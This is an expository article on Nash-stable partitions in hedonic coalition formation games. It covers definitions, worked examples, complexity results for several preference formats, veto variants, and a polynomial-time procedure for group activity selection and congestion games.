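# Nash-stable partitions in coalition formation games: when they exist and when ordinal preferences suffice to find them in polynomial time

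## What is a Nash-stable partition?

A hedonic coalition formation game, or hedonic game, models how agents divide into groups when each agent cares only about who else is in its own group. The agents may be people, firms, political parties, robots or software. A partition, which is a division of all the agents into groups, is Nash stable if no agent would rather join another existing group or be alone while everyone else stays where they are. The name refers to the Nash equilibrium of game theory, in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice.

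*Core stability in hedonic coalition formation* (Woeginger, 2012) mentions households, sport clubs, research networks, political parties and trade unions as groups that form in this way. Hedonic games simplify these settings by assuming that players care only about who is in their own coalition. A chess club member may have strong views about the other members, but is indifferent to whether two rival clubs merge. Coalitions also have no money to share out, so their members cannot pay somebody to stay.

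The idea goes back to *Hedonic Coalitions* (Drèze and Greenberg, 1980), in which agents care about both the goods they consume and the coalition they belong to. Drèze and Greenberg found that reaching a Pareto optimal outcome, in which nobody can gain without somebody else losing, might require transferring goods between coalitions. They also introduced two concepts of "individual stability", for outcomes in which no individual has both the incentive and the opportunity to change coalitions.

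Two papers published about twenty years later studied coalitions without goods. Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001), in *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, studied games in which a player's payoff depends only on the members of her coalition, and looked for outcomes that no group would want to break away from. Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002), in *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, also considered moves by single agents. Suksompong (2015), in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, credits them with the definition of Nash stability used today. According to the short history in *Single-Deviation Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games with Constrained Coalition Sizes* (2025), the subject has had steady attention only since those two papers.

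### The definitions

Let N = {1, …, n} be the set of agents. A coalition is any non-empty subset of N. Each agent i has a preference relation ≽ᵢ over the coalitions that contain i, where S ≽ᵢ T means that i likes S at least as much as T. If T ≽ᵢ S also holds, i is indifferent between the two; otherwise i strictly prefers S, written S ≻ᵢ T. The relation must be complete (i can compare any two of its coalitions) and transitive (if S ≽ᵢ T and T ≽ᵢ U, then S ≽ᵢ U), so each agent can rank its coalitions from best to worst, possibly with ties.

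*Hedonic Games with Graph-Restricted Communication* (Igarashi and Elkind, 2016) gives a small example of a parliament with three parties. The left-wing party most prefers a coalition with only the centrists, then being alone, then a coalition of all three parties, and finally a coalition with only the right. This ranking covers all four coalitions that contain the left-wing party, so its preference relation is complete.

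An outcome of the game is a partition π of N: a collection of coalitions that do not overlap and that together contain every agent. Write π(i) for the coalition in π to which agent i belongs. Agent i has a Nash deviation from π if there is some X, either another coalition of π or the empty set, such that

X ∪ {i} ≻ᵢ π(i).

Taking X to be the empty set means going off alone. The partition π is Nash stable if no agent has a Nash deviation, or, in the positive form that Dimitrov and Sung (2006), in *Top Responsiveness and Nash Stability in Coalition Formation Games*, prefer, if

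π(i) ≽ᵢ X ∪ {i} for every agent i and every X in π ∪ {∅}.

Individual rationality is a weaker requirement than Nash stability. A partition is individually rational if π(i) ≽ᵢ {i} for every agent i, so that nobody would be better off alone. Every Nash-stable partition is individually rational, because X can be the empty set. The converse is false, since the partition in which everybody is alone is always individually rational but is Nash stable only if no agent prefers joining another agent to being alone.

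Under Nash stability, an agent can move without anyone's consent, even to join a coalition whose members don't want it or to leave one whose members need it. For this reason Dimitrov and Sung call Nash stability the strongest of the stability notions based on moves by individuals. Individual stability is weaker because it gives the members of the receiving coalition a veto. However, a Nash deviation moves only one agent, and the other coalitions stay as they are. If two agents in different large coalitions would both prefer to form a pair, no single Nash deviation can achieve this. Core stability covers joint departures of this kind.

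This is more realistic for groups with open membership, such as the tables in a canteen, than for law firms. In *Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players*, Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga (2011) argue for looking at individual moves because agents in many distributed settings have too little communication or trust to organise a joint departure.

### A game with three agents

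Suksompong gives a game with three agents. Each single agent has value 0, each pair has value 1, and the set of all three has value −10. An agent's utility for a coalition is the sum of the values of all the coalition's subsets that contain the agent. An agent gets 0 alone and 0 + 1 = 1 in a pair. It gets 0 + 1 + 1 − 10 = −8 when all three are together, because it then belongs to two pairs and the triple. So each agent prefers either pair to being alone, and being alone to the full group.

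Three agents can form five partitions.

| Partition | A Nash deviation | Nash stable? |
|---|---|---|
| {1}, {2}, {3} | Agent 1 joins agent 2 and goes from 0 to 1 | No |
| {1, 2}, {3} | None | Yes |
| {1, 3}, {2} | None | Yes |
| {2, 3}, {1} | None | Yes |
| {1, 2, 3} | Agent 1 leaves to be alone and goes from −8 to 0 | No |

In the second row, agent 1 could go off alone, which would lower its utility by 1, or join agent 3, which would leave its utility unchanged. Neither is a strict improvement, so neither is a Nash deviation. Agent 2 is in the same position. Agent 3 is alone and would like a partner, but the only coalition it can join is {1, 2}, and joining would take its utility from 0 to −8, so it has no Nash deviation either. The same reasoning applies to the third and fourth rows with the agents relabeled.

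The partition in the second row is stable even though agent 3 does worse than the other two. Stability only rules out profitable moves, so it doesn't guarantee fairness. Agent 1 likes agents 2 and 3 equally, so it has no reason to move. If it liked agent 3 even slightly better, it would leave agent 2 to join agent 3, and the partition would no longer be stable.

### Why only the ranking matters

Each test in this game depended only on how one agent ranked two coalitions, so replacing −8 with −1 or minus one million would not change the table.

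Nash stability is an ordinal notion, meaning that it depends on which coalitions each agent prefers but not on how strongly. To prove this, suppose that two utility assignments u and v rank coalitions alike: for each agent i, uᵢ(S) ≥ uᵢ(T) exactly when vᵢ(S) ≥ vᵢ(T). Agent i has a Nash deviation to X under u when uᵢ(X ∪ {i}) > uᵢ(π(i)), which holds exactly when the same inequality holds for v. The two assignments therefore have the same Nash deviations from every partition π, and so the same Nash-stable partitions. Nash stability also involves no comparison of utilities between agents, so different agents' utilities need not be in the same units.

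Other goals, such as maximizing total utility, lack this property. In the game above, the three partitions with a pair all have a total utility of 2. If we multiply agent 3's utilities by 100, its ranking stays the same, but the two partitions that give it a partner now have a total of 101. The partition {1, 2}, {3} still has a total of 2, so it no longer ties for the highest, although all three partitions remain Nash stable.

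Each agent ranks coalitions, and its ranking of the other agents as individuals does not determine how it ranks coalitions. Suppose agent 1 likes agent 2 better than agent 3 and likes both better than being alone. Aziz and colleagues show how two simple rules turn this ranking into different preferences over coalitions. If agent 1 judges a coalition by its best other member, it is indifferent between {1, 2} and {1, 2, 3}. If it judges by the worst other member, it strictly prefers {1, 2} to {1, 2, 3} and is indifferent between {1, 2, 3} and {1, 3}.

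### How large is the input?

An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of its input, such as the square or the cube. Computer scientists use this as a rough dividing line between practical and impractical algorithms. Whether an algorithm for hedonic games runs in polynomial time depends heavily on what counts as the input.

Agent i belongs to 2ⁿ⁻¹ possible coalitions, because each of the other n − 1 agents is either in or out. That makes four coalitions with three agents, 512 with 10, more than 500 million with 30, and about 563 trillion with 50. Nobody could write down or remember a ranking of that many coalitions.

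A full list would also distort the measure of speed, as Woeginger shows for this "trivial encoding". Up to smaller factors, the list for n agents has length L ≈ 2ⁿ. The number of partitions is roughly cⁿ ˡᵒᵍ ⁿ for some constant c, so an algorithm that tries every partition takes time of about L raised to the power log log L. This is not quite polynomial in L, but the exponent grows very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and leaving constants aside, it is still below 6 for 50 agents. An impractical brute-force search thus looks almost acceptable because its running time is measured against an extremely long input. Woeginger was studying core stability, but the same arithmetic applies to Nash stability. A useful result therefore has to bound the running time by a power of n.

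The first of two ways to do this is to consider only preferences that have a short description. In an additively separable game, for example, each agent assigns a number to every other agent and judges a coalition by the sum of its other members' numbers. A game with n agents can then be described by n(n − 1) numbers, or 2,450 for 50 agents. More generally, Peters and Elkind (2015), in *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, call a class of games polynomially representable if each game in it can be described by a string of length polynomial in n, and a polynomial-time procedure can determine from that string which of any two coalitions an agent prefers.

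A format that always gives short descriptions can't cover every hedonic game, because there are far more possible rankings than short strings. Some formats can describe every game, but for some games the description is exponentially long. One such format, due to the economist Coralio Ballester, lists for each agent only the acceptable coalitions, meaning those at least as good as being alone. How an agent ranks the unacceptable coalitions doesn't affect Nash stability, because no stable partition puts an agent in one, and an agent that already does at least as well as it would alone won't move to one. The list is short when each agent finds few coalitions acceptable and very long when agents find many acceptable.

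The second way is to leave the preferences unwritten and let the algorithm query them. Igarashi and Elkind describe this as the oracle model. The algorithm submits an agent i and two coalitions X and Y that contain i, and the oracle reports in a single step whether i prefers X, prefers Y or is indifferent. This preference oracle works for any hedonic game and reveals only ordinal information. An algorithm that runs in time polynomial in n can make only polynomially many queries, so for large n its queries cover a tiny fraction of each agent's ranking.

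If a class of games is polynomially representable, the procedure that compares coalitions can serve as the oracle, so any polynomial-time oracle algorithm also runs in polynomial time on the written description. The converse does not follow, because an algorithm that adds up or sorts the numbers in an additively separable game may have no counterpart that uses only comparisons.

### Checking a partition and finding one

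Checking whether a given partition of n agents is Nash stable is easy, because each agent has at most n − 1 alternatives to its current coalition. An agent who is alone can join any of the other coalitions, of which there are at most n − 1. An agent who has company can join any of at most n − 2 other coalitions or go off alone. The check therefore takes at most n(n − 1) comparisons, whether they come from an oracle or from a short description of the preferences. For 50 agents that is at most 2,450 comparisons, although each agent's full ranking has hundreds of trillions of entries. Core stability is harder to check, because any subset of the agents might want to break away.

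Finding a stable partition by checking every possible one is practical only when there are few agents. Three agents have five partitions, but 10 agents have 115,975, and the number soon grows too large for any computer to check. A polynomial-time algorithm has to avoid this search by exploiting some regularity in the preferences.

When no such regularity is available, the usual evidence that a problem is hard is a proof that it is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check in polynomial time. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Nobody knows such an algorithm, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

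Deciding whether a game has a Nash-stable partition is in NP whenever the game has a short description of the kind that Peters and Elkind define, because a stable partition serves as the proof. Whether the problem is also NP-complete depends on which preferences the description allows. For some kinds of preferences, a theorem guarantees that a stable partition exists, so the yes-or-no question is trivial. Finding a stable partition can still be easy or hard in those cases.

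## Does a Nash-stable partition always exist, and how hard is it to tell?

Some hedonic games have no Nash-stable partition, and two agents are enough for this to happen. Suppose that agent 1 would rather be alone, while agent 2 would rather be with agent 1:

{1} ≻₁ {1, 2} and {1, 2} ≻₂ {2}.

Two agents can form only two partitions. If they are apart, agent 2 benefits from joining agent 1, and if they are together, agent 1 benefits from leaving, so neither partition is Nash stable. In this game, which Aziz and colleagues call the stalker game, agent 1 can always leave but can't stop agent 2 from following.

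Adding agents 1 and 2 to any other game produces a game with no Nash-stable partition, provided that both prefer being alone to any coalition with an outsider. A Nash-stable partition is individually rational, so neither agent could share a coalition with an outsider, and then one of the two would want to move.

In many larger games, whether a pursuit happens depends on what other agents do. Suppose a third agent enters, agents 1 and 3 both like being a pair best, and agent 2 would rather be alone than share a coalition with agent 3. Then {1, 3}, {2} is Nash stable, because agent 1 has company it likes and agent 2 could join agent 1 only by joining agent 3 as well. If agent 3 had a coalition it would rather join, it would leave agent 1 alone, and agent 2 would pursue agent 1 again. A game may contain hundreds of such pursuits, and it then has a Nash-stable partition only if every pursued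 agent can find suitable company at the same time. Working out whether that is possible can be very hard.

Agents can also pursue each other in a ring. Woeginger gives a game with three agents that has no core-stable partition, and it has no Nash-stable partition either:

- agent 1: {1, 2} ≻ {1, 3} ≻ {1} ≻ {1, 2, 3}
- agent 2: {2, 3} ≻ {1, 2} ≻ {2} ≻ {1, 2, 3}
- agent 3: {1, 3} ≻ {2, 3} ≻ {3} ≻ {1, 2, 3}

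If all three are together, anyone gains by leaving. If all three are alone, anyone gains by joining another. If agents 1 and 2 are a pair, agent 2 leaves to join agent 3, and the other two possible pairs break up in the same way. Each agent prefers any partner to being alone, so a newcomer is always welcome and the game has no individually stable partition either. In the two-agent game, by contrast, staying apart is individually stable. The same instability occurs in any ring with an odd number of agents if each accepts only its two neighbors, one at a time, and prefers the next agent to the previous one. Pairing always leaves at least one agent alone, and the agent just before it gains by joining it.

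### Three ways to write down preferences

Some games have a Nash-stable partition and others don't, so a natural algorithmic problem is to decide whether a given game has one. Three input formats matter most for this problem.

The first is Ballester's list of acceptable coalitions, known as an individually rational coalition list. In the two-agent game, agent 1's list contains only {1}, and agent 2's list is {1, 2} followed by {2}.

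Agents may instead have anonymous preferences, which depend only on the size of a coalition. Woeginger's example is a chess club in which any even size is fine, but an odd size leaves somebody without an opponent. In a game with n agents, n rankings of the numbers 1 to n are enough to describe such preferences. The two-agent game is also anonymous, since agent 1 prefers size 1 to size 2 and agent 2 prefers size 2 to size 1.

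Logical formulas suit agents who like some coalitions and dislike the rest. The variables are the names of the other agents, and each is true if that agent is in the coalition. An agent with the formula "2 and not 3" likes any coalition that contains agent 2 but not agent 3. In the two-agent game, agent 1 has the formula "not 2" and agent 2 has the formula "1". Games in this format are called Boolean hedonic games. A formula can be much shorter than a list. With 50 agents, agent 1's formula "2 or 3 or … or 50" takes one line, but a list would have to include every coalition containing agent 1 except {1}. Formulas can also express any division of coalitions into liked and disliked, since descriptions of the liked coalitions can be joined with "or".

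None of the three formats guarantees a Nash-stable partition, because all three can express the two-agent game. Deciding whether one exists is in NP for all three.

### Hardness when only group size matters

Ballester (2004), in *NP-completeness in hedonic games*, proved that deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete when each agent lists its individually rational coalitions in order of preference, and also when agents rank only group sizes. The same holds for core stability and individual stability. The result for group sizes is more surprising, because agents don't care who is in their group and the whole game fits in a small table.

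*Complexity of Hedonic Games with Dichotomous Preferences* (Peters, 2016) gives a short proof for an even simpler case, in which each agent likes at most four sizes and dislikes all the others equally. The proof is a reduction, which translates a problem already known to be NP-complete, exact cover by 3-sets, into a question about games. The problem is to decide, given 3q elements and m sets of three elements each, whether one can choose some of the sets so that every element lies in exactly one chosen set.

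Peters numbers the sets from 1 to m and assigns the group size 12k to set k. The game has three kinds of agents.

| Agents | Number | Sizes they like |
|---|---|---|
| Element agents | One for each element | 1, and 12k for every set k that contains the element |
| Filler agents for set k | 12k − 3 | 1, 3 and 12k |
| Pursuer | One | 2 |

Suppose first that an exact cover exists. For each chosen set k, its three element agents and its 12k − 3 fillers form a coalition of size 12k, which all of them like. The fillers of every other set form groups of three, which they also like. The pursuer is alone and unhappy, but it can reach size 2 only by joining another agent who is alone, and there is none. The partition is therefore Nash stable.

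Now suppose the game has a Nash-stable partition. Element agents and fillers like being alone, so each of them must be in a coalition of a size it likes, or it would leave. The pursuer therefore can't be in a pair, since its partner would dislike size 2. No other agent can be alone, because the pursuer would join it. Every element agent and filler must therefore be in a coalition whose size is 3 or a multiple of 12. These sizes are all multiples of 3, and so is the number of element agents and fillers, so the pursuer can't be in any of these coalitions and must be alone. An element agent doesn't like size 3, so it must be in a coalition of size 12k for some set k that contains its element. Exactly 12k agents like that size, namely the fillers of set k and its three element agents, so all of them must be in that coalition. The sets whose coalitions form in this way make up an exact cover.

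Suppose the elements are a to f and the sets are {a, b, c}, {c, d, e} and {d, e, f}. The game has 70 agents: six element agents, 9 + 21 + 33 = 63 fillers and one pursuer. The first and third sets form an exact cover, so there is a stable partition with one coalition of 12, one of 36, seven groups of three and the pursuer alone. If we replace the third set with {c, d, f}, no exact cover exists, because only the first set covers a and b, and it shares c with both of the others. No partition is then stable, because in each one some agent either wants to move or is alone and the pursuer wants to join it.

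The translated game has 3q + 6m² + 3m + 1 agents, so writing it down takes polynomial time. Deciding whether such games have Nash-stable partitions is therefore at least as hard as exact cover. The limit of four liked sizes is possible because exact cover stays NP-complete when each element appears in at most three sets.

### What makes a preference format hard

One could prove hardness format by format, with a new reduction each time. Peters and Elkind instead looked for features that make any format hard. They begin with each agent's attitude to other individuals. An agent's friends are those it likes at least as much as being alone, and everybody else is an enemy. Their theorem covers any polynomially representable class of games that can express the following preferences, whichever agents (at most three) are each agent's friends and however it ranks them:

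- The agent ranks pairs as it ranks friends, so it prefers a pair with a better friend.
- The agent would rather be alone than be with enemies and no friends, with one friend and at least one enemy, or with two friends and at least five enemies.

If a computer can also write down these games in polynomial time, deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete for the class. The conditions are weak, since they don't specify how an agent compares two large coalitions or whether it prefers two friends to one.

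The proof translates a version of the satisfiability problem. A formula consists of clauses of three literals each, where a literal is a variable x or its negation ¬x. The problem is to decide whether the variables can be set to true or false so that every clause has at least one true literal. In the version that Peters and Elkind use, each variable appears exactly four times, twice plain and twice negated. They create one agent for each clause and nine for each variable.

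| Agent | Friends, best first |
|---|---|
| Clause agent | The agents for its three literals |
| x₁ (first plain appearance) | Its clause, "plain", "main" |
| x₂ (second plain appearance) | Its clause, "plain", "spare" |
| ¬x₁ (first negated appearance) | Its clause, "negated", "main" |
| ¬x₂ (second negated appearance) | Its clause, "negated", "spare" |
| Main | x₁, ¬x₁ |
| Plain | x₁, x₂ |
| Negated | ¬x₁, ¬x₂ |
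| Spare | x₂, ¬x₂ |
| Pursuer | Main |

Suppose this game has a Nash-stable partition. Because agents dislike their enemies, every coalition has one or two agents, and paired agents must be friends. The main agent can't be alone, because the pursuer would join it, and it won't stay with the pursuer, who is its enemy. So it must be with x₁ or ¬x₁. We set x to false if the main agent is with x₁ and to true if it is with ¬x₁, so the main agent is always paired with a false literal.

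No clause agent can be alone either, since every literal agent likes its own clause best and would join it. Each clause agent is therefore with one of its literals, and that literal must be true. Suppose instead that x is false but a clause agent is with one of the plain appearances of x. That appearance must be x₂, because x₁ is with the main agent. The plain agent is then alone, since both of its friends are with other agents. But x₁ prefers the plain agent to the main agent and would move, so the partition is not stable. The same argument works when x is true. Every clause thus contains a true literal, and the formula is satisfiable.

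In the other direction, we can use a satisfying assignment to choose the pairs. Each clause agent is paired with one of its true literals, the main agent with the first false appearance, and the plain or negated agent with the second. Any true literals not paired with a clause agent are paired with the remaining helpers. Some helpers may stay alone, but only if each agent that likes them has a partner it likes better. The pursuer is always alone and can't improve. The smallest formulas of this type have three variables and four clauses, and the corresponding games have 31 agents.

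To prove hardness for a new format, one now only has to check the theorem's conditions. For individually rational coalition lists, Peters and Elkind conclude that the problem is NP-complete even if each agent lists only three coalitions besides being alone, all of them pairs. The theorem also applies when an agent judges a coalition by the average value of its members, by the median of the other members, or by the midpoint between the best and the worst. It also applies to some games in which agents rank one another, and to games with additive utilities. Sung and Dimitrov (2008) had already proved hardness for additive utilities in *Computational Complexity in Additive Hedonic Games*.

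The conditions are sufficient for hardness but not necessary, so a format that fails them may still be hard. Peters and Elkind suggested looking for easier problems among formats with few levels of preference. If agents can only divide coalitions into liked and disliked, for example, they can't rank three friends in strict order, so the theorem doesn't apply.

This restriction is not enough for Nash stability. Peters showed that the problem stays NP-complete with only two levels, even if each agent likes at most four coalitions and none of these has more than two members. If each agent likes at most two coalitions, the problem takes polynomial time. Suppose agent i likes only A and B. If the other members of A form a coalition without i, i could join them, so stability requires that i is already in B. Each such rule links two coalitions, and fast algorithms exist for logical problems whose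 rules each have at most two parts. With a third liked coalition C, the rule would become "if the others in A form a coalition without i, then i is in B or C", which has three parts, so this method no longer works. Peters left the case of three liked coalitions open.

### Boolean games with veto rights

With arbitrary logical formulas, deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is also NP-complete, because a formula can express any short list of liked coalitions. Letting coalitions block some moves may make stability easier to achieve. *Finding Nash Stable Coalitions under Membership Rights in Boolean Hedonic Games* (Conati, Niskanen and colleagues, 2026) studies games in which members veto an agent's entry or exit only if the move would make them worse off. A partition with no remaining deviations is called individually stable under an entry veto and contractually Nash stable under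 an exit veto.

Either veto gives the two-agent game a stable partition. The two agents stay apart if agent 1 can veto agent 2's entry, and they stay together if agent 2 can veto agent 1's exit.

Conati and colleagues give an example in which the exit veto and the entry veto block different moves. Agent 1 likes only {1, 2}, agent 2 likes only {2, 3}, and agent 3 likes only {1, 2, 3}. In the partition {1, 2}, {3}, agent 2 wants to join agent 3, who wouldn't mind, but agent 1 would veto the exit. Agent 3 wants to join the pair, but agent 1 would veto the entry. The partition is therefore stable only if agents can veto both exits and entries. The partition {1}, {2, 3} is Nash-stable, because agent 2 is happy and neither of the others can reach a coalition it likes by moving alone.

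In Boolean games generally, both existence and complexity depend on the type of veto. Peters had shown that an individually stable partition always exists and can be found in polynomial time. Conati and colleagues proved that a contractually Nash-stable partition, which relies on an exit veto, may not exist, and that deciding whether one does is NP-complete. They then also required the partition to be core stable or Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without somebody else losing.

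| Required of the partition | Difficulty of deciding whether one exists |
|---|---|
| Nash stable | NP-complete |
| Individually stable | One always exists |
| Contractually Nash stable | NP-complete |
| Individually stable and Pareto optimal | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Contractually Nash stable and Pareto optimal | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Contractually Nash stable and core stable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

Σ₂ᵖ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, a sequence of problem classes that starts with NP. For a problem in NP, one must decide whether there is a solution that passes a quick check. For a problem in Σ₂ᵖ, one must decide whether there is a solution that withstands every possible objection. Each objection can be checked quickly, but there may be exponentially many. To check Nash stability, one only has to go through a short list of moves, but to show that a partition is Pareto optimal, one has to rule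 out every other partition. The Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are the hardest in Σ₂ᵖ, and most computer scientists believe they are harder than any problem in NP.

The table omits the combination of individual stability and core stability. Peters proved that every Boolean game has a partition with both properties, so deciding existence is trivial. His paper also shows that finding such a partition is hard for arbitrary formulas, although Conati and colleagues cite him for the claim that an algorithm can do it in polynomial time. If every agent has the same formula and some coalition satisfies it, a core-stable partition must contain a coalition that does. Finding the partition is therefore at least as hard as finding an assignment that satisfies the formula.

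Conati and colleagues also wrote programs for the three Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems using SAT solvers, which are highly optimized tools for finding assignments that satisfy a logical formula. One solver finds a partition that is stable under the chosen veto. Another searches for an objection, either a Pareto improvement on that partition or a group that would break away from it. If there is no objection, the program returns the partition. Otherwise it adds a rule that excludes every partition open to the same objection, and tries again. For example, if a group would break away, at least one member of that group must be happy in every later partition.

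The test games had between 20 and 160 agents, with 20 games of each size. Conati and colleagues generated random social networks with friendly and hostile links, and gave each agent a short formula about its neighbors. These are the average times in seconds, with the longest in parentheses:

| Agents | Individually stable and Pareto optimal | Contractually Nash stable and Pareto optimal | Contractually Nash stable and core stable |
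|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.3 (0.5) | 0.3 (0.6) | 0.3 (0.6) |
| 60 | 11.8 (29.7) | 5.6 (13.8) | 5.3 (7.8) |
| 100 | 95.9 (269.9) | 28.8 (61.9) | 29.7 (48.9) |
| 160 | 1082.4 (2789.3) | 131.5 (215.2) | 143.6 (271.6) |

All the games with 100 agents took less than five minutes. The problem with the entry veto was the slowest, even though individual stability on its own is easy. Its average time grew about elevenfold between 100 and 160 agents, so this method may be too slow for much larger games. The formulas had at most three alternatives of at most three conditions each, and games with more complicated preferences could take longer.

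### What hardness leaves open

If a problem is NP-complete for a class of games, it is very unlikely that any polynomial-time algorithm solves it for every game in the class. A fast algorithm may still work for most of the games people care about, or for all the games in a smaller class. A hardness result carries over to any format that can express the hard games, but not to one that excludes them.

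In the games with liked group sizes, deciding whether a Nash-stable partition exists is NP-complete when each agent likes up to four sizes, but *Individual-Based Stability in Hedonic Diversity Games* (2019) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for when each agent likes only one. If nobody's liked size is 1, putting everybody in a single coalition is Nash stable, because the only possible move is to go off alone, which nobody wants.

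Some restrictions guarantee a stable partition in every game. In the majority games that Peters studied, friendship is mutual, and an agent likes a coalition if at least half of its members are the agent's friends. The agent counts as a member but not as its own friend, so no agent likes being alone and the two-agent pursuit can't occur.

To find a Nash-stable partition, choose separate pairs of friends and separate trios of mutual friends so that together they include as many agents as possible, and leave everybody else alone. An algorithm that Hell and Kirkpatrick published in 1984 does this in polynomial time. Every agent in a pair or trio is happy. Suppose that an agent left alone could become happy by moving:

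- If it joined another lone agent, the two would have to be friends, and we could have made them a pair.
- If it joined a pair, it would need to be friends with both members, and we could have made the three a trio.
- If it joined a trio, it would need at least two friends there. We could have paired it with one of them and made the other two members a pair.

In each case the new arrangement would include more agents than the original, which already included as many as possible. So no agent can gain by moving, and the partition is Nash stable.

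## Why is a stable partition always reachable when agents choose activities and dislike crowding?

Majority games always have a Nash-stable partition because friendship is mutual. A shared dislike of crowding also guarantees one, even if agents disagree about everything else. In the usual setting, agents choose among activities. For example, a workshop might offer a hike, a bus trip and a table tennis tournament on a free afternoon. Each participant cares about which activity they get and how many others choose it, but not about who the others are. If nobody prefers a more crowded version of the same activity, some assignment is Nash stable, and a simple procedure finds one in at most n(n + 1)/2 moves.

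### The model

Darmann, Elkind and colleagues (2014) introduced the model in *Group Activity Selection Problem* after some of them had to plan an afternoon of activities for a seminar. Each of n agents takes part in at most one of m activities. An agent ranks all pairs of an activity and a number of participants, counting itself, along with the outside option of doing nothing, and ties are allowed. I'll write X2 for "activity X with two participants".

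An assignment is Nash stable if no agent would rather take the outside option or switch to another activity. An agent considering a switch must count itself among the new activity's participants. If activity X has three participants and activity Y has two, an agent at X compares being one of three at X (X3) with being one of three at Y (Y3).

The input is short. Each ranking has nm + 1 entries, so 50 agents with 10 activities rank 501 options each.

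Darmann and colleagues turn these games into hedonic games by adding a dummy agent for each activity. A real agent accepts company only in coalitions with exactly one dummy, and it ranks these by which dummy they contain and how many real agents there are. Being alone is the outside option. In their version the dummies are indifferent among all coalitions, which allows a spurious Nash-stable partition when there are at least two activities. All the dummies form one coalition and every real agent is alone, so no real agent can join a coalition with just one dummy. If each dummy instead prefers to avoid the other dummies, this partition is no longer stable, and the Nash-stable partitions correspond to the Nash-stable assignments.

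An agent has decreasing preferences if, for every activity X, it likes X1 at least as much as X2, X2 at least as much as X3, and so on. This doesn't restrict how it compares different activities. For example, it may prefer table tennis with eight players to hiking alone.

If agents cared only about group size and preferred smaller groups, putting each agent alone would be stable. If activities came in unlimited copies, giving each agent a private copy of its favorite would be stable too. The problem is harder when activities are scarce, because if there is only one tennis table, the agents who like it best must share it or settle for something else. Preferences that decrease with group size also rule out the irregular tastes that made Ballester's problem NP-complete.

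One later variant of the model, from *Group Activity Selection on Social Networks* (2017), requires the participants in each activity to be connected in a social network.

### Adding agents one at a time

The procedure starts with no agents and adds them one by one, restoring stability before adding the next. Suppose the agents already present are in a stable assignment, and call the current number of participants in each activity its base number.

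1. The newcomer takes its best option, given that joining an activity raises the number there by one.
2. If it chose an activity, that activity now has one participant more than its base number. If some member now strictly prefers to leave, it moves to its best alternative.
3. The activity it left is back at its base number, and the activity it joined, if any, has one too many. Repeat step 2 there.
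4. The round ends when no member of the crowded activity wants to leave, or when an agent takes the outside option.

At any moment, then, at most one activity is above its base number, and none is below. An agent outside the crowded activity who hasn't moved in this round has no reason to move, because its situation is the same as at the start, when it was content, and no alternative has become less crowded.

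An agent who moves to an activity Y won't move again in the same round. When it moved, it liked Y with one participant above Y's base number at least as much as any other activity with one participant above that activity's base number, including the one it left. For the rest of the round, Y never has more participants than that, and joining any other activity would bring that activity to at least one above its base number. Since preferences are decreasing, the agent still likes Y at least as much as when it moved, and no alternative becomes more attractive than it was in that comparison.

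So each agent moves at most once per round. With k agents present, a round takes at most k moves, counting the newcomer's arrival, and it ends with all k agents in a stable assignment. Adding all n agents takes at most

1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2

moves, which is 1,275 for 50 agents.

Every decision in this procedure is a comparison of two options by one agent, so a preference oracle is enough. Throughout a round, an agent deciding whether to move has the same options, namely each activity with one more than its base number, and the outside option. It therefore needs to find its favorite only once per round, which takes m comparisons. The total is at most m·n(n + 1)/2. For 50 agents and 10 activities, this is 12,750 comparisons, while the number of possible assignments is 11⁵⁰, or about 10⁵².

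### An example with three agents

Suppose that agents a, b and c choose between X and Y, and that all of them like doing nothing least. Their rankings, best first, are:

- a: X1, Y1, X2, Y2, X3, Y3
- b: X1, X2, Y1, Y2, X3, Y3
- c: Y1, Y2, X1, X2, Y3, X3

If they arrive in alphabetical order, the procedure takes five moves.

| Move | At X | At Y |
|---|---|---|
| a arrives and prefers X1 to Y1 | a | – |
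| b arrives and prefers X2 to Y1 | a, b | – |
| a leaves X, preferring Y1 to X2 | b | a |
| c arrives and prefers Y2 to X2 | b | a, c |
| a leaves Y, preferring X2 to Y2 | a, b | c |

Now a and b both prefer X2 to Y2, and c has its first choice, so the assignment is stable. The bound for three agents is six moves.

Agent a moves once in each of the three rounds and ends up with its third choice, even though it arrived first. The order of arrival doesn't affect the outcome in this example, because only one assignment is stable. It does affect the number of moves. If the agents arrive in the order c, b, a, nobody has to move after arriving.

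### Congestion games, and a cycle

The result predates group activity selection. Milchtaich (1996), in *Congestion Games with Player-Specific Payoff Functions*, studied games in which each of n players chooses one of r strategies, and a player's payoff never rises with the number of others who choose the same one. How fast the payoff falls can differ from player to player. The outside option is a strategy whose payoff doesn't depend on how many players choose it, so m activities give r = m + 1 strategies. Milchtaich added players one at a time to prove that every such game has an equilibrium, and gave the same bound of n(n + 1)/2 steps.

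One of Milchtaich's motivations was biology. In a 1979 experiment, a researcher fed six sticklebacks from the two ends of a tank. On average, the fish divided themselves in proportion to the food supply, so no fish could eat faster by changing ends. Milchtaich's theorem implies that such an equilibrium exists for any number of fish and feeding places, even if the fish differ in their tastes and their fear of predators. The theorem assumes that each agent adds equally to the crowd, which here means that fish at the same place eat equally fast. If some fish are better competitors than others and there are at least three places, an equilibrium may not exist.

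The procedure above adds agents one at a time. Milchtaich also considered the case where all agents are present from the start, in any assignment. Some sequence of at most r·n(n + 1)/2 moves, each to the mover's best option, then leads to a stable assignment.

This sequence can be found by holding all the agents in place and releasing them one at a time. When a released agent moves, it may push out another, as before, and this chain takes at most k moves if k agents are free. But the agent also leaves a vacancy, which another agent may fill, leaving a new vacancy, and so on. In this second chain, no agent returns to a strategy it has left, so each agent moves at most r − 1 times. The two chains together take at most k + k(r − 1) = rk moves, and summing over all n releases gives the bound. For 50 agents and 10 activities, that is 14,025 moves.

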